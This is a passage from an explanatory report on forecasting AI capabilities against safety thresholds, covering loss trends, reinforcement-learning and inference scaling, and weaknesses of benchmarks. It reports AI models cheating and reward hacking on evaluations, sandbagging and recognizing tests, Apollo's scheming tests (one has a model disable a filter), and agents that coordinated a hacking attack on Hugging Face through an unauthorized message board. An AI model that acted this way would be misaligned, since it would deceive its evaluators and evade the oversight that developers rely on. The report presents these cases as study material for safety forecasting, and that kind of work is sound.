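The series also speeds up sharply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent automation, though AI has already contributed to the design of the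 most recent models.

Going from 0.76 to the window of 0.68 to 0.70 would take five or six months at the recent rate and about three years at the earlier one. The recent rate comes from less than a year of data, so it is unreliable for long extrapolations, but a developer that planned around the earlier rate could have its safeguards ready years too late.

OpenAI plotted this series of losses against dates, so outsiders can't use it to fit a scaling law. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) observes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that a plot of the same losses against training FLOP would be useful. The existing graph doesn't show how much of each fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better recipes, which a developer would need to know to apply the trend to a particular planned model.

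Pachocki matched abilities to levels of loss afterwards, and he stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. His claim about 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore only that something important will happen there, not what it will be. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, adds that loss and mathematical ability could have improved together without one causing the other, since almost everything about these models improves over time.

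### Problems with measuring loss

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It doesn't reflect progress outside pretraining, such as reasoning in steps before answering. Nobody knows the lowest value a perfect model could reach.

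The unknown floor is the irreducible loss in the earlier scaling law. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach this floor, but each small improvement to bring a bigger gain in intelligence. Suppose the floor on OpenAI's code is 0.50. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 then removes 27% of the reducible loss. If the floor is 0.60, the same fall removes 44%. A forecaster who sees loss falling more slowly can't tell from the graph whether capabilities are also improving more slowly.

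Part of the comparison problem comes from tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. A tokenizer that produces fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict, so the loss per token goes up even if the model understands the text equally well. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by spreading the total loss over the same number of tokens:

$$\ln \text{PPL}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{n_B}{n_A}\,\ln \text{PPL}_B$$

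Here *n_A* and *n_B* are the numbers of tokens that tokenizers A and B make from the same text, and PPL_B is model B's perplexity. If tokenizer B makes 5% fewer tokens than A, model B's log-perplexity of 0.904 becomes 0.859.

This could affect OpenAI's series, because the company switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for the switch. If they don't, and the new tokenizer splits OpenAI's code into fewer tokens, GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 by more than the graph shows. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because the held-out sample is small.

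Microsoft has provided the one direct comparison between companies. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI work, announced that its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison works because OpenAI gave Microsoft access to the test set and both companies use the same tokenizer. For other developers, Suleyman suggests bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the text's length in bytes instead of the number of tokens. They would also need a shared test set that none of them had trained on.

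A model with a low average loss can also make serious mistakes. Veličković (2026), of Google DeepMind, shows that if a transformer (the usual language-model design) can confidently copy a sufficiently long sequence, there must be another sequence that it copies wrongly while its log-perplexity, or average loss per token, approaches zero. In his example, the model is given a long row of zeros ending in a one, but predicts a zero in the last position. If the row has 1,000 tokens and the model predicts the first 999 almost perfectly but gives the correct last token a probability of 0.1%, the loss on that token is 6.9, while the average over the row is only about 0.007. Two models with nearly equal losses could therefore perform very differently on a task that depends on a few exact tokens, such as a memory address in an exploit.

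### The gains that loss does not register

The third weakness on Pachocki's list matters most for forecasting. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as evidence that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

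Suppose a forecaster in 2023 had predicted GPT-5.2's base loss perfectly and converted it into benchmark scores with a curve fitted to GPT-4 and earlier models. The forecaster would have expected a model about as capable as GPT-4, missing most of the gain despite knowing the exact loss.

Kaplan put numbers on this when he replied to Pachocki in December 2026. He set base losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. IT之家 reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

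| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the pretraining loss hardly changed. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, so better pretraining does seem to help, although the two models may also have differed in post-training.

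Loss may be more informative about the newest models than about those from 2023 to 2025. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's base models began improving again with GPT-5.3, and that the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 is large. A developer whose planned model combines a much lower loss with more post-training needs to forecast both, and forecasting one well is little evidence that it can forecast the other.

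### A common limit on loss

Besides using perplexity to track progress, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they reach a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He also wants shared standards for evaluating models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, and for challenging the arguments that they are safe, to be ready by the time anyone first uses such a model. The business news site PYMNTS points out that he did not specify the first limit or a date.

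Crossing such a limit would be far easier to predict than crossing most thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Delphi team predicted its largest model's loss within 0.2%, which would be an error of about 0.001 at a log-perplexity of 0.70. A developer with a similarly accurate ladder of proxy models could know before a run whether it was likely to cross the limit.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that developers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he doesn't think a limit on loss would work by itself, partly because reinforcement learning raises capabilities without changing pretraining loss. For example, a limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

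According to IT之家, Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure once it became a target. A limit on pretraining might also push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach an agent to pursue the score itself or goals its developer didn't intend. He would combine capability benchmarks of finished models with several other safeguards, including direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, auditors inside the companies, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor.

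Kaplan's objections apply more strongly to using loss as a limit than to using it as one input to a forecast. A forecaster has no reason to manipulate its own measurement and can add a separate estimate for reinforcement learning, though making that estimate is difficult.

### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

Researchers have spent much less time on scaling laws for reinforcement learning than on those for pretraining. The most extensive early study is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.) The researchers fitted a curve that rises and then levels off:

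$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

*R*(*C*) is the model's success rate on held-out problems after *C* units of reinforcement-learning compute. *R₀* is its success rate at the start, and *A* is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute. *C*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the compute at which it has made half the possible gain, and *B* controls how sharply the curve rises.

Some changes to the training recipe raised the model's performance ceiling, while many others only helped the model approach it faster. The recipe that looks best in a short run can therefore be worse than others in a long one. The curve extrapolated well when the recipe was stable. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the result at 100,000.

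A twofold extrapolation is modest, and it is much harder to estimate the ceiling from shorter runs. Suppose a model starts at 20% and *B* is 1. One curve has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point at 10,000 GPU-hours, and another has a ceiling of 80% and a halfway point at 15,000. After 2,500 GPU-hours they predict 28.0% and 28.6%, a difference that noise could easily hide. At 40,000 GPU-hours they predict 52% and 64%. The ceiling is uncertain in much the same way as the irreducible loss in pretraining, but the developer may have to estimate the ceiling while the planned model is already in training.

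The ceiling also depends on the base model. When Khatri and colleagues applied their recipe to a larger model, it leveled off much higher than the 8-billion-parameter one, so the developer can't take *A* for the planned model from a curve fitted to a small proxy. It could instead fit a trend in *A* across models of several sizes, with a long reinforcement-learning run at each, or wait for the planned model's base version and fit the curve to the early part of its post-training. The second option is more reliable but comes after pretraining, when the weights already need protection. Either way, the curve predicts success on held-out problems like those used in training, and doesn't show whether practice at mathematics also makes the model better at breaking into networks.

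The move to reasoning models shows how much a new kind of post-training can disturb a trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Pimpale and colleagues had suspected that reasoning models would make their forecasts too low.

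Better pretraining and better post-training may also reinforce each other. Zhang and colleagues found that base models trained with more compute often scored lower than ones trained with less, while the best scores they could reach after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. More compute seems to have increased what post-training could bring out, even where the base models' own scores didn't show it. This is a reason to forecast the finished model's score instead of adding a fixed bonus to the base model's score.

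### Computation per answer

Users can also get better answers from a reasoning model after training has ended, by letting it reason for longer or by having it try many times and keeping the best attempt. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* examines charts of both methods that plot scores against computation on a logarithmic scale. Between scores of about 20% and 80%, the points fall close to a straight line, so each additional percentage point requires multiplying the computation by a constant factor. The line has to bend near the top because no score can exceed 100%.

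A hundredfold increase in computation per answer has typically raised scores from 20% to 80%. In that range, a tenfold increase adds about 30 points and a doubling adds about nine. A forecast that leaves out the computation per answer could therefore be off by more than all the errors in the loss law combined. The developer should forecast a score for each of several amounts of computation per answer, including the amount a well-funded attacker might use.

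The charts that OpenAI published with o1 in 2024 suggest that reinforcement learning takes more computation than longer reasoning to produce the same improvement. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation used for either, but the line for reinforcement learning was only about half as steep. If 100 times as much computation per answer raises a model's accuracy from 20% to 80%, the same gain through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much training computation. The developer pays for that training only once, however, while users pay for longer reasoning on every question. The ratio comes from one developer's charts for one benchmark, so it may not apply elsewhere.

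The benefit of many attempts also depends on the task. Forethought notes that sampling many solutions is practical when someone can easily check which one works. An attacker, for example, can run an exploit to see if it succeeds. Checking a hundred proposed laboratory procedures would take a hundred experiments, so more computation would help much less there.

### Tools and cooperating agents

Developers and users keep improving what surrounds a model long after pretraining. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) is an early attempt to measure the gains from tools, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. It compares them by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques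 had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

These figures come from models that are now several generations old, and each applies to the benchmark it was measured on. They still show how large the omission can be. A 20-fold gain equals 1.3 tenfold steps of compute, more than half the distance between the largest proxy and the planned model in the invented example. But forecasters should check for overlap before multiplying such gains together. Two techniques may fix the same mistakes, and an efficiency estimate based on finished models, like the figure of 60 times a year, already includes part of the gain from post-training.

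The effect of several agents working together is harder to express as a multiple of compute. Agents that work independently resemble repeated attempts. If each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 64%. This estimate is too optimistic for real copies of one model, because they tend to fail for the same reasons.

Agents that share their progress can do much better than independent ones. In the earlier example of a ten-step task, an agent that gets each step right 70% of the time finishes the whole task in 2.8% of attempts. With two agents working separately, the chance that at least one finishes is about 5.6%. If the second agent can instead recognize a failed step and retry it before the work continues, each step succeeds 91% of the time and the whole task succeeds 39% of the time. Allowing a third try at each step raises the success rate for the whole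 task to 76%. The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, that failed steps are easy to recognize and that a failure does no lasting damage. A failed login that alerts the defenders would break the last assumption.

A developer that tested its proxies as single agents would see only the 2.8%. It could rerun some of those tests with several agents and a shared record of progress to measure how much cooperation helps the proxies. The planned model could benefit more, because an agent has to be fairly capable before it can spot another agent's mistakes.

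## Gaps in what was measured on the proxies

Every forecasting method described so far starts from the proxies' test results, so any error in those results carries over to the forecast for the planned model. NIST therefore asks developers to consider how reliable and complete the proxies' evaluations are. A forecaster can try to correct for gaps that bias the forecast in a known direction, but other gaps only make it more uncertain.

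### Weak elicitation

If evaluators put too little effort into elicitation, they underestimate the proxies' capabilities and the forecast is too low. In the invented example, the largest proxy scores 13% and the planned model is forecast to score 65%. Suppose better prompts and tools would have raised the proxy's score to 26%. If they raise the logit of the score by the same amount at every scale, the planned model will score 81% with them, 16 points more than the developer prepared for.

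The forecast can also be too high if evaluators worked harder on the newer proxies than on the older ones, because the trend then includes improvements in the evaluators' methods. Rerunning the older proxies with the new prompts and tools corrects this. A developer can do this for its own models, but for competitors' models it often has only published scores, which may have been measured under different conditions.

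When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, for example, it reported a score 5.5 points above that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, Astra ran at a reasoning setting called "xhigh" and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. If Fable had scored 50% on those 113, its score on all 122 could have been anywhere from 46% to 54%, a range wider than Astra's lead. A mismatch like this makes a forecast more uncertain without clearly biasing it.

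### Flawed tasks and different test software

Even human-checked benchmarks can contain many errors. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, so at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems were faulty. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower models' scores and leaked problems raise them, but the two effects don't necessarily cancel.

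Epoch AI corrected its FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's. If 20% of the answers are wrong, a model that can solve 10% of the problems scores about 8%, while a model that can solve 90% scores about 72%. A curve through such scores flattens too early, so the forecast is too low. After a correction, the forecaster has to score the proxies again, because the old and new results aren't comparable.

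Other flaws make a test too easy. When METR (2026) revised its test suite in January, it changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or were easy to reward-hack. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, so it biases a forecast upward if evaluators count it as success.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A forecaster who tested one model with the standard harness and its successor with the other could see a gain of about 37 points even if the two models were equally capable. Using the standard harness for every model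 gives a fair trend, but it understates what users with better software will get.

### When the proxies reach the top of the test

A test can't show how good a model is once the model solves nearly all of it. This has become a serious problem for METR's time horizons, one of the best-known measures of AI progress. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

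$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

To put an upper limit on *h*, METR needs long tasks that the model fails, and it had few. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. If all five take exactly 16 hours and β is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve 2.5 of them on average, and one with a 55-hour horizon would solve 3.9. The result therefore depends heavily on one or two tasks, and chance could easily account for the difference.

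*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described its task suite as "nearly saturated", even though METR had just raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable when measured with that suite. A ceiling like this mainly widens a forecast at the upper end, but it also biases the forecast downward if someone records "at least 16 hours" as 16 hours and fits a curve through it.

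Cheating can matter even more than a shortage of long tasks. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months, roughly their recent pace. A model that cheats on a task may or may not be able to do it without cheating, so counting the run as either a failure or a success could misstate its ability.

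The human times are uncertain too. METR used the average time of the people who succeeded at each task and treated it as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without that assumption. Including the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which suggests that METR's published values are somewhat low. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so forecasters can rely more on METR's growth rate than on the horizon of any one model. However, the doubling time could still be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, and testing this would take data that METR hasn't released.

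A steady doubling time may also not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a constant rate as the time they take humans grows. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly got harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extending the growth rate from the years when models' horizons were in that easier range is likely to overestimate later horizons.

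METR has since added harder tasks, including more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results from November 2026, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Longer tasks let METR measure longer horizons, but the errors that ErnestScribbler found could be larger where METR has to estimate the human time instead of measuring it.

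Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a dangerous activity depends on this kind of judgment, a forecast based on coding tasks will probably overestimate how well the planned model can do it.

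### Harms without a test

Developers can forecast only what someone has measured. When no test exists for a harm, the forecast usually omits it, which in effect treats its risk as zero. This omission always biases the estimate of total risk downward, and more data on other harms does not correct the bias.

METR's tasks show how such an omission can go unnoticed. According to METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, none of the original tasks involved interacting with other autonomous agents. METR thought that working with or against other agents would probably make tasks harder. But in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, hundreds of them cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR later investigated and found that the agents had been exchanging messages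 on an unauthorized board. A forecast based on tests of single agents would not have covered their ability to cooperate.

### Behavior too rare for a small test

A test can also cover the right harm but use too few queries. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 test queries, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, 100,000 user queries would produce about 300 dangerous answers. Assuming the rate is zero because the test found none biases the forecast downward, and the bias grows with the number of users.

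Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more information from each test query. Instead of recording whether one answer was dangerous, they estimate the probability *p* that the query produces a dangerous answer, which they call its elicitation probability. Even a query that the model almost always refuses has some small probability of working. The danger in a large deployment comes mostly from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers extrapolate those. They convert each probability to a score:

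$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

For many kinds of data, extreme value theory (the statistics of unusually large values) predicts that the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If ψ(*n*) is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

$$\psi(n) \approx c + d\,\ln n$$

Jones and colleagues fit *c* and *d* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the number of queries expected in use. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The line then predicts a probability of about one in 460 for the most dangerous of 10,000 queries, and one in 60 for the most dangerous of 100,000. A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably not have elicited the behavior.

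They tried this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000.

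The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. But overestimating is safer than underestimating, and only 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The method assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claims to attackers who don't adapt. Someone who studies the model's refusals and changes tactics could find much more effective queries than the method predicts, so the forecast would be too low. To save compute, the researchers mostly measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, not of a complete and useful answer.

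The line extends from a few queries to many for the same model, so it can improve the measurements of a deployed proxy. The developer still has to estimate how the elicitation probabilities will change in the planned model, whose safeguards may be different.

### Early-warning tests that gave little warning

When a dangerous ability is too advanced to measure, evaluators sometimes test for simpler abilities that should appear first. Developers' safety policies rely on these precursor tests to show when a model is nearing a capability threshold. The tests work only if the simpler abilities do appear first, and Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) is a rare attempt to check this.

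Apollo wanted early warning of scheming, in which a model deceives or undermines its developers to pursue its own goal. In May 2024, it built precursor tests of whether a model can reason about itself and keep track of what someone else knows. In one test of self-reasoning, a model had to write an email containing a certain word, but a filter scrambled that word in its output, so it had to notice and disable the filter. In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself, in which a model discovers that its goal conflicts with its developers'. Later it ran 22 models 100 times on every test. Each test had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

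The precursor scores predicted the scheming scores poorly. Apollo tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty, looking for a rule such as "no model below 30% on the precursors scores above 10% on scheming". The rules that held were mostly trivial, and many useful-looking ones missed models that schemed. The easy versions had some predictive value, but the hard versions had none or were misleading.

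Apollo thinks the hard precursor tests failed because they depended on a single unusual insight. Models rarely have a reason to suspect that someone is altering their output, so even very capable ones often didn't check and scored zero. A model could therefore develop the dangerous ability before it passed the test meant to warn of it. A precursor that is harder than the ability it should precede biases the forecast downward.

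The precursor scores may have predicted the scheming scores poorly partly because the scheming tests measure both whether a model is able to scheme and whether it is inclined to, and a test of skill can't be expected to predict inclination. General capability was strongly correlated with the precursor scores (0.82) but only weakly with the scheming scores (0.41), which fits this explanation. Apollo also calls its analysis less rigorous than a published paper. The study is therefore not strong evidence against precursors in general, but a developer should test its own precursors on several generations of models before relying on them. Apollo recommends measuring the dangerous ability directly wherever possible.

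### From test scores to real work

Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to what people can do with a model. The best direct evidence in biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with access to language models or with only the internet. The novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Language models already did well on written biology tests, so a forecaster might have expected them to help a lot.

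The trial didn't find one. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with anything from a modest decrease in success to a substantial increase. They suggest that forecasts from written tests overstate the danger from novices, but so few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out an important effect. It also tested models from mid-2025 and didn't measure what a skilled biologist could do with one.

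In software research, developers have begun to publish success rates on their own staff's tasks. In his November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's 80% horizons, extrapolated to current models, are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict, so the gap is widening.

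METR's highest measured 80% horizon in early 2026 was four hours, 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. The rest of the gap comes from using a general capability index to extrapolate horizons for newer models. METR had also expected its task times to look long, because an expert who already knows a project may finish a task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR timed. Naam acknowledges this but points out that a factor of ten doesn't explain the whole gap.

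The gap also depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. At a success rate near 50%, then, the agents could handle tasks of a couple of hours, not 16 minutes. October's agents did better on the longer tasks than March's had done on tasks half as long, so at these lower success rates, the length of task that agents could handle more than doubled in seven months. Naam's finding of slow growth therefore doesn't hold at every success rate. The lower rates are often the relevant ones for misuse, because an attacker who can check the result and try again doesn't need to succeed 80% of the time.

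OpenAI's average also depends on the mix of work, since its figures varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If they handed over harder tasks, the figures understate progress. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, so some apparent successes may not be real.

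Still, Naam is probably right about the direction. Benchmarks favor tasks that a computer can score, and developers can most easily train models on these same tasks by reinforcement learning. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But it warned that the index behind this estimate covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real gain. A forecast of real-world ability from such scores will tend to be too high, by an amount that differs between activities. The bias should be smaller for exploits, which are easy to check, than for laboratory work.

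### Models that respond to the test

Models can also distort their own results. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use, and one that underperforms on purpose hides an ability it has. Both bias a forecast downward. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz worries about deliberate underperformance in GPT-6.2 Astra. He also thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which would raise its scores wherever a model does the grading. These are one commentator's impressions and are not based on measurements.

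Evaluators can look for such behavior in a model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning before release. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about whether the measurements might be misleading. Both checks depend on the developer's cooperation, so a forecaster who uses a competitor's model as a proxy usually can't repeat them.

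Small proxies are probably too weak to recognize a test or fail it on purpose, so a trend fitted to their scores predicts how the planned model will score if it also tries its best. If the planned model holds back and scores below that trend, the developer may wrongly conclude that the forecast was too high.

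## Turning the uncertainty into a probability of crossing a threshold

In the invented example, the developer forecasts that its planned model will score 65% on a benchmark of some dangerous skill. Suppose it has set the capability threshold at a score of 85%. The 20-point gap is safe only if the forecast is unlikely to be that far off. To judge this, the developer needs a prediction interval, the range within which the planned model's score should fall with a stated probability. If it can estimate how likely each possible score is, it can also calculate the probability of crossing the threshold by adding up the probabilities of all scores above 85%.

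The forecast could miss because the scores vary by chance, because several versions of the same curve fit the proxies about equally well, or because the developer chose the wrong kind of curve. The two gaps between the proxies and the planned model could also make it miss: the planned model will differ from its proxies in more than scale, and the evaluations may have missed some of what the proxies can do. Standard statistical methods deal well with chance variation and with uncertainty about which version of the curve is right, but they leave out both gaps, which contribute most of the risk in the example.

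### Noise in the scores

Some noise comes from the limited number of questions in a benchmark. If a model can solve 65% of all questions of a certain kind, its score will typically be off by about 3 points on a random 200 of them and by about 12 points on a random 15.

Scores also rise and fall between one checkpoint and the next, even at the end of training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured this as the relative standard deviation of a model's last *n* checkpoints:

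$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-\bar m)^2}$$

Here *mᵢ* is the score at checkpoint *i* and *m̄* is the average. For models with a billion parameters, scores on the science test ARC-Challenge varied by 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints. The researchers also trained 20 such models that differed only in their random starting values or the order of their training data. Benchmarks with noisier scores between checkpoints also had larger differences between these models (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). A developer can therefore estimate much of the variation between runs from a single run. This may not work for an ability that some runs acquire and others don't.

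Heineman and colleagues then used Bhagia and colleagues' ladder to forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's results on 30 tasks. The forecasts were worse on tasks where the large model's score fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.65. Differences in noise therefore account for about 43% of the variation in error between tasks, leaving more than half to other causes, such as a badly fitting curve.

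They also argue that noise in the large model's score sets a lower limit on the error a forecaster should expect. If the score moves by 2% between checkpoints, a forecast that lands within 0.5% was partly lucky. One accurate forecast on a noisy benchmark is therefore weaker evidence for a method than an equally accurate one on a steady benchmark.

Averaging the small models' last few checkpoints reduces the noise with almost no extra compute. In forecasts of the loss on correct answers, it lowered the error on 20 of the 30 tasks. The error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K but rose from 7.7% to 8.9% on the programming test HumanEval. Forecasting this loss instead of the usual score gave a smaller relative error on 73% of the benchmarks. Forecasting the loss helps less when the threshold is a level of accuracy, because the developer still has to convert the loss into accuracy.

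### Refitting the curve many times

The bootstrap is the usual way to measure how noise affects a forecast. The forecaster draws a random sample of the data points, allowing repeats, then fits the curve to that sample and records the forecast. After the forecaster does this thousands of times, the middle 95% of the forecasts gives a 95% interval.

Pimpale and colleagues used 10,000 such samples to calculate the intervals around their forecast dates for agent benchmarks. The distributions had longer tails toward late dates than early ones. For RE-Bench, the interval covered nearly eight years, even though every sample assumed the same kind of curve. The bootstrap doesn't account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

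The developer in the example has too few proxies for a bootstrap, because any sample that repeats a proxy leaves at most two distinct points to determine three unknowns. The developer can instead add random noise to each proxy's measured loss, refit the curve and repeat. If the noise in each loss has a standard deviation of 0.007, the forecast loss has a standard deviation of about 0.04, nearly six times as large. The sigmoid converts this to a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logit scale, which probably understates the uncertainty because the example treats the sigmoid as known.

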